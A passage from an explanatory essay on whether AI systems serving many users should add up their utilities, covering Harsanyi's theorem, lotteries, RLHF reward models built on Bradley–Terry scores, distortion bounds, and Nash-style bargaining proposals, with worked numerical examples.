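Fleurbaey proves that this conflict is general. Suppose we accept dominance and respect unanimous preferences only when some group shares the same risk equally and everyone else faces no risk. Then an option is better whenever it has a higher expected value on some weighted sum with no negative weights. Unless Fleurbaey's own approach uses such a sum, it violates this condition on unanimous preferences, so the utility of people long dead can affect which risks the living should take, which he regards as a serious problem. An egalitarian who rejects lottery Pareto can therefore still face a strong argument for the sum, but that argument also relies on gambles.

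Harsanyi's theorem never supported the sum for people who reject lottery Pareto, so they lose no support for it when lotteries are removed. Rejecting the principle also doesn't tell them how to rank outcomes that are certain. Fleurbaey's method works with the sum, with prioritarian rules and with a version of leximin.

### When people's fates are linked

In *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle*, Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2018) compare two policies for a large population. Under one, there is an even chance that everyone does well or everyone does badly. Under the other, each person has an independent even chance of doing well, so about half the population almost certainly will. Harsanyi's premises make the policies equally good, for the same reason they made it irrelevant whether Ann and Bob won their fruit together or separately.

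The first policy always treats people equally, but it risks a catastrophe for everyone. Fleurbaey suspects that we fear such catastrophes mainly because they could threaten later generations, and a complete evaluation would already include those generations' interests. His approach therefore favours shared fates when the results are otherwise comparable.

Al-Najjar and Pomatto leave the choice open by applying the Pareto principle only to gambles in which people's results are independent. They also require that when one group gets its best outcomes and everyone else gets their worst, only the group's size matters. If everyone's vNM utility runs from 0 to 1, these conditions imply that the decision maker maximises the expected value of φ(average utility) for some increasing function φ. If φ is the square root, the first policy is worth 0.5 and the second about 0.71, so the decision maker prefers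 separate risks. If φ is the square, the values are 0.5 and 0.25, and the preference reverses.

When outcomes are certain, there are no risks to correlate, and φ does not affect the ranking because a higher average always gives a higher value of φ. A decision maker who follows Al-Najjar and Pomatto then ranks outcomes by the sum of these utilities. So someone who rejects lottery Pareto because they care about shared risks need not object to adding utilities when outcomes are certain.

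## What does this mean for AI systems that add up their users' utilities?

An AI system that serves many people has to handle conflicts between what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers who think such systems should maximise people's combined preferences usually justify this with Harsanyi's theorem. But the numbers developers have in practice mostly come from people's choices between fixed pieces of text, not between gambles.

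### Can only a sum avoid harming everyone?

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives a blunt version of the argument, claiming that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead an AI to make a choice that is bad for every person it serves. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want on reflection.) The post replaces Harsanyi's premise of Pareto indifference with two others: the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and everyone strictly prefers the same option in at least one pair.

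For outcomes that are certain, the claim is false, because adding square roots and leximin both satisfy outcome Pareto.

The post's proof depends on lotteries. Suppose every user is indifferent between A and B, and every user prefers C to D. Then every user prefers a 99 per cent chance of A with a 1 per cent chance of C to a 99 per cent chance of B with a 1 per cent chance of D, so the AI must prefer it too. This holds however small the chance of C or D is, so by continuity the AI can't prefer B to A. Swapping C and D shows that it can't prefer A to B either. The AI must therefore be indifferent whenever every user is, which is Pareto indifference, and Harsanyi's theorem then implies that its utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities.

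The claim is true of an AI that faces gambles and ranks them by the expected value of something other than a weighted sum of vNM utilities. The prioritarian who refused to let Ada and Ben toss a coin for (100, 100) ranked gambles this way. But an AI could instead calculate each user's expected utility first and then add the square roots. It would accept that coin toss, and it would never choose a gamble when another was better for everyone, but it would violate the independence axiom. In the comments, the post's author considers a similar fix, a special rule for unanimous cases, and concedes that it would be hard to deny that this is an improvement.

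One commenter doubts that the AI should satisfy the vNM axioms. Suppose one user wants nearly the whole universe turned into paperclips and another wants staples, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight for control. To leave neither user worse off than fighting, the AI has to choose by lottery, because choosing paperclips or staples with certainty would give one of them nothing. But in a vNM ranking, a coin toss can't rank above both of its possible results. Another participant suggests using the coin to decide which of two vNM rankings to give the AI. The first commenter replies that the users would then have chosen the lottery themselves, and that neither ranking would represent what they jointly want.

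Even without gambles, a rule can harm everyone if it lets a person's weight vary with the outcome. In another commenter's example, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. If we double Bob's number for prostate cancer because it mostly affects men, and Alice's for breast cancer because it mostly affects women, the totals are 210 for the prostate cancer cure and 180 for the breast cancer cure. The AI then funds the prostate cancer cure, although both Alice and Bob prefer the breast cancer cure.

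The post also argues that people value equality only because they are averse to risk, and that their utilities already reflect this aversion. The second claim could only be true of vNM utilities. Ratings of outcomes that are certain needn't reflect anyone's attitude to risk, so a designer who adds ratings can't use this argument to answer an egalitarian.

### Weights that change over time

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people, companies or countries that could build one machine to act for both of them, but might build competing machines if they can't agree. A policy is a rule for what the machine does after each observation. Critch looks for policies to which no alternative would give both sides higher expected utility, when each side calculates its expected utility using its own beliefs.

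In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. The table gives the utility each expects if the robot maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that add up to 1.

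| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Starts at 1/2, then shifts | Gives Alice the cake if it looks red, and Bob if it looks green | **27** | **27** |

Both players prefer the last policy to splitting the cake, but no fixed weights produce it. Critch proves that the robot has to multiply each player's weight by the probability that player assigned to the robot's observations. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. When the players have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and we get Harsanyi's formula.

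Alice and Bob have in effect made a bet. Each expects 27, but whichever colour appears, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Their total utility is 30, whereas splitting the cake would have given 40. As in the earlier duel, they agree only because their forecasts contradict each other. Pitis criticises a similar bargaining scheme because its results are worse for society when the machine knows more than its users, and recommends trying to unify the users' probabilities. Critch's rule is a more convincing account of what two self-interested parties would sign than of how to serve them well.

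If both players know exactly what each policy will bring, they have nothing to bet on. But Critch's argument still relies on chance, because it assumes the machine can choose between policies at random. Without randomising, the players might agree on a policy like the television station's compromise, which no weighting of their utilities would lead the machine to choose.

Pitis finds that weights also have to change when users discount the future at different rates. The same problem arises for one person with two goals, such as work and play. In Pitis's example, a day of play is worth 0.5, and each later day counts half as much as the one before. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each later day counts 90 per cent as much as the one before.

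| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

An AI that adds these values will play today and plan to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

To prevent this, Pitis multiplies each goal's weight by its discount factor every day. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from that point on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the AI starts working. If the two goals belonged to different users, this solution would increasingly favour the patient one, whose weight would be more than 350 times the other's after ten days. Pitis suggests letting the weights drift back towards their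 starting values, which gives up some consistency so that the first day's priorities don't determine the AI's choices for ever.

This example involves no chance, so an AI that adds discounted utilities can have this problem even when every outcome is certain. Pitis proves a more general theorem, that no fixed weights can satisfy the vNM axioms, Pareto indifference and consistency over time when discount rates may differ. That proof does rely on lotteries, because it uses Harsanyi's theorem and random mixtures of policies.

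### Scores learned from comparisons

Critch and Pitis take the users' utilities as given, but companies that train language models usually have to infer them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores every response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

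The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone choosing response x over response y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

We can rearrange this to give

r(x) − r(y) = log [P / (1 − P)],

which is the log odds of choosing x. If people choose x 75 per cent of the time, its score is 1.10 higher than y's. The difference is 2.20 if they choose x 90 per cent of the time, and 4.60 if they choose it 99 per cent of the time.

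So the spacing of the scores reflects how consistently people choose. It isn't a vNM scale, because nobody has chosen between gambles. It may not measure strength of preference either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that people's answers also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and the instructions they received.

We can test whether scores of this kind fit people's choices. If people choose x over y 73 per cent of the time, and y over z equally often, each difference in score is 1, so they should choose x over z 88 per cent of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choices generally fail such tests if people pay more attention to some pairs than to others. The fitted scores can then reverse the ranking that people would give after careful thought. Choices can also pass the test for the wrong reason, for example because people consistently favour familiar formats.

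To see what adding such scores does, suppose response X contains a dangerous medical error and response Y contains a spelling mistake. Ada is healthy and notices only the spelling mistake. Ben has the illness the medical error concerns, but the error is hard to spot.

| | How often they choose X | Score of X minus score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99% | 4.60 |
| Ben | 20% | −1.39 |
| Sum | | **3.21** |

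The sum favours X, although Ben has much more at stake. If someone highlighted the medical error and Ben then chose Y 99.5 per cent of the time, his difference would be −5.29 and the sum would favour Y, even though the danger to him would be the same. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the related point that people will almost always choose a response that fixes an error, whether it is an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

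Adding Bradley–Terry scores is close to Edgeworth's idea of counting just-noticeable differences. At the usual threshold of 75 per cent, one such difference always equals a score gap of 1.10, so the scores share a unit. But using this unit gives extra influence to users who discriminate finely, like the connoisseur who got the better wine. Pitis observes that adding scores like these is common and matches the form of Harsanyi's sum, but describes it as a practical extension of the theory that lacks the same ethical justification.

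Most developers fit one reward model to everybody's choices, rather than separate scores for each user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) points out that when people disagree, this combines their preferences. The result can differ from the sum. In an example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70 per cent of users give a response a utility of 1, compared with 0 for the alternative, and the other 30 per cent give it a large negative utility. If that utility is −10, the average is −2.3. But the first group chooses the response 73 per cent of the time, so the response wins 51 per cent of all comparisons. The reward model therefore gives it the higher score, and would still do so if the minority's utility were −1,000.

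*The Sign Estimator* proposes fitting scores to match which response wins most comparisons, ignoring how much it wins by. This ranks responses by average utility if users' differences from the average are symmetrical. In simulations, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But users' differences aren't symmetrical in the example above, so the new method would also select the response that the minority hates.

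### How much can comparisons hide?

Collecting more comparisons doesn't always help. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses x over y with log odds of β(u(x) − u(y)), where β is the same for everyone and measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility that the method achieves.

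Here is a version of their main example with β = 5. About 20 per cent of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. When A is compared with another response, the first group nearly always chooses A, and the second group chooses the other response only 62 per cent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. If each user makes only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and each of the others averages 0.08.

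With many possible responses, no method can do much better than guess. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can be as high as

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

or about 2.5 when β is 5. For large β, standard RLHF can be about twice as bad as this even when nothing restricts the trained model. If it has to stay close to the original model, as developers usually require, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons.

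Nash learning therefore selects a lottery, and the proof uses the users' average utility as the lottery's value. This assumes that utilities that explain choices between fixed responses also apply to lotteries. The ratio also depends on where we set the zero point. If we add 1 to every utility in the example, the averages become 1.20 and 1.08, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.1. Both issues make the size of the distortion hard to interpret. Still, even if we should maximise average utility, we may not be able to tell from comparisons which response does so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that researchers can't use pairwise choices to identify how preferences vary among annotators, and need rankings of three or more responses.

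An AI can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving people different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to users who belong to several overlapping groups. The method achieves Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for every group at once, and the distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite response. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-affected group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This works for coffee because Ada's cup doesn't affect Ben, but it can't settle what a hospital or a television station should do when everyone must live with the same decision.

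Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how strong their preferences are. They collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much someone would pay to replace one response with another. Participants reported that these judgements took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than plain choices. Training on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than training on choices alone, so the amounts contain information that the Bradley–Terry model misses. The amounts also involve no gambles, which makes them more like preference-strength utilities than vNM utilities. But the payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally to the same person. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so the results depend on which options are on the list. They present their method as a way to learn the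 developer's preferences, so they don't claim to have solved the problem of comparing people.

### Bargaining from a fallback

An AI that can't compare its users' units could look for a fair bargain between them. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested several ways to do this, based on a rule by the mathematician John Nash. The rule maximises the product of the users' gains over a fallback, which is what they get if they don't agree:

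(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Here dᵢ is user i's utility in the fallback. Like the plain product rule, this rule doesn't depend on anyone's unit. It also doesn't depend on their zero points, because subtracting dᵢ cancels them.

The choice of fallback now matters a lot. We could set each user's fallback at the worst that everyone else could do to them, but then bargaining would start from a world in which all the others are trying to make that user miserable. If we instead used a world without people, no bargain could improve on it for everyone if even one user preferred that world to any other.

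Kosoy's solution builds up from smaller groups. For one person, the AI does whatever that person likes best. For a larger group, we imagine removing each member in turn and find the best bargain for those who remain. A user's fallback is the lowest utility they would get from any of these bargains.

Suppose Ada's utility is 1 if she exists and 0 if she doesn't, while Ben's is −1 if she exists and 0 if she doesn't. An AI that served only Ada would let her exist and one that served only Ben wouldn't, so the fallbacks are 0 for Ada and −1 for Ben. If Ada exists with probability p, the product of their gains over these fallbacks is p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. With nine people like Ada and one like Ben, each of the nine would have a 90 per cent chance of existing. One hostile person has less influence in a larger group, but still an alarming amount.

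The AI has chosen a lottery, and the formula multiplies expected utilities, so the formula needs vNM utilities, just as Harsanyi's theorem does. If the AI has to pick an outcome for Ada and Ben without a lottery, both options give a product of 0 and the rule ranks them equally. Bargaining removes the need for a common unit, but it doesn't help a designer who has only ratings and can't use lotteries.

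In another version, the fallback is that everyone dies, on the assumption that this would happen without a safe AI. Every user then gets an outcome they consider at least as good as death. Someone whom millions of people want to hurt might not get much more than that, so Kosoy suggests two rounds of bargaining. The first treats each user's wishes about other people's experiences as already satisfied, and its result becomes the fallback for the second. Users could still benefit from lying about their utilities, for example by claiming that a tolerable outcome is worse than death. Kosoy proposes giving each user an AI lawyer, but a critic replies that the lawyer would have the same incentive to lie.

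### Are these the right preferences to combine?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the preferences developers collect are often the wrong ones to add. They argue that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to what people want for their own welfare. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure how much they would enjoy it, but doesn't show whether the model should write them. When annotators judge whether a response is harmful or truthful, they aren't reporting their own welfare. If most of them fail to notice a kind of discrimination, a system trained on their combined judgements may harm the people who face that discrimination.

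This objection doesn't depend on lotteries. Even if a reward model perfectly captured annotators' judgments of how harmful each response is, its scores wouldn't be anyone's utilities.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people may be unable to compare some options, and that comparing utilities between people requires an ethical justification that utility theory can't provide. Incomparable options needn't rule out sums, since Danan and colleagues derived a set of weighted sums for people who leave some lotteries unranked. The need for an ethical justification is harder to avoid, because every way of choosing units favours some users over others.

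Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow standards that the people affected could agree on, with different standards for different roles. For example, copyright holders might have a veto over the use of their work, and the people most at risk from harmful content might have more say in what counts as harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people with different values will find it easier to agree on such standards than on a single scale for everyone's preferences. They also think no developer has the incentives to build an AI that impartially serves all of humanity.

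This approach still involves trade-offs. When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards those people would accept hypothetically, but what they would accept may depend on the fallback if they don't agree, as it does in Kosoy's proposals. Giving more say to the people most affected can also backfire if the AI then adds up scores across topics, as in the example of the two cancer cures. Still, an agreed standard can make some comparisons unnecessary. For example, an AI that must never give dangerous medical advice can reject response X without weighing Ada's dislike of spelling mistakes against Ben's health.
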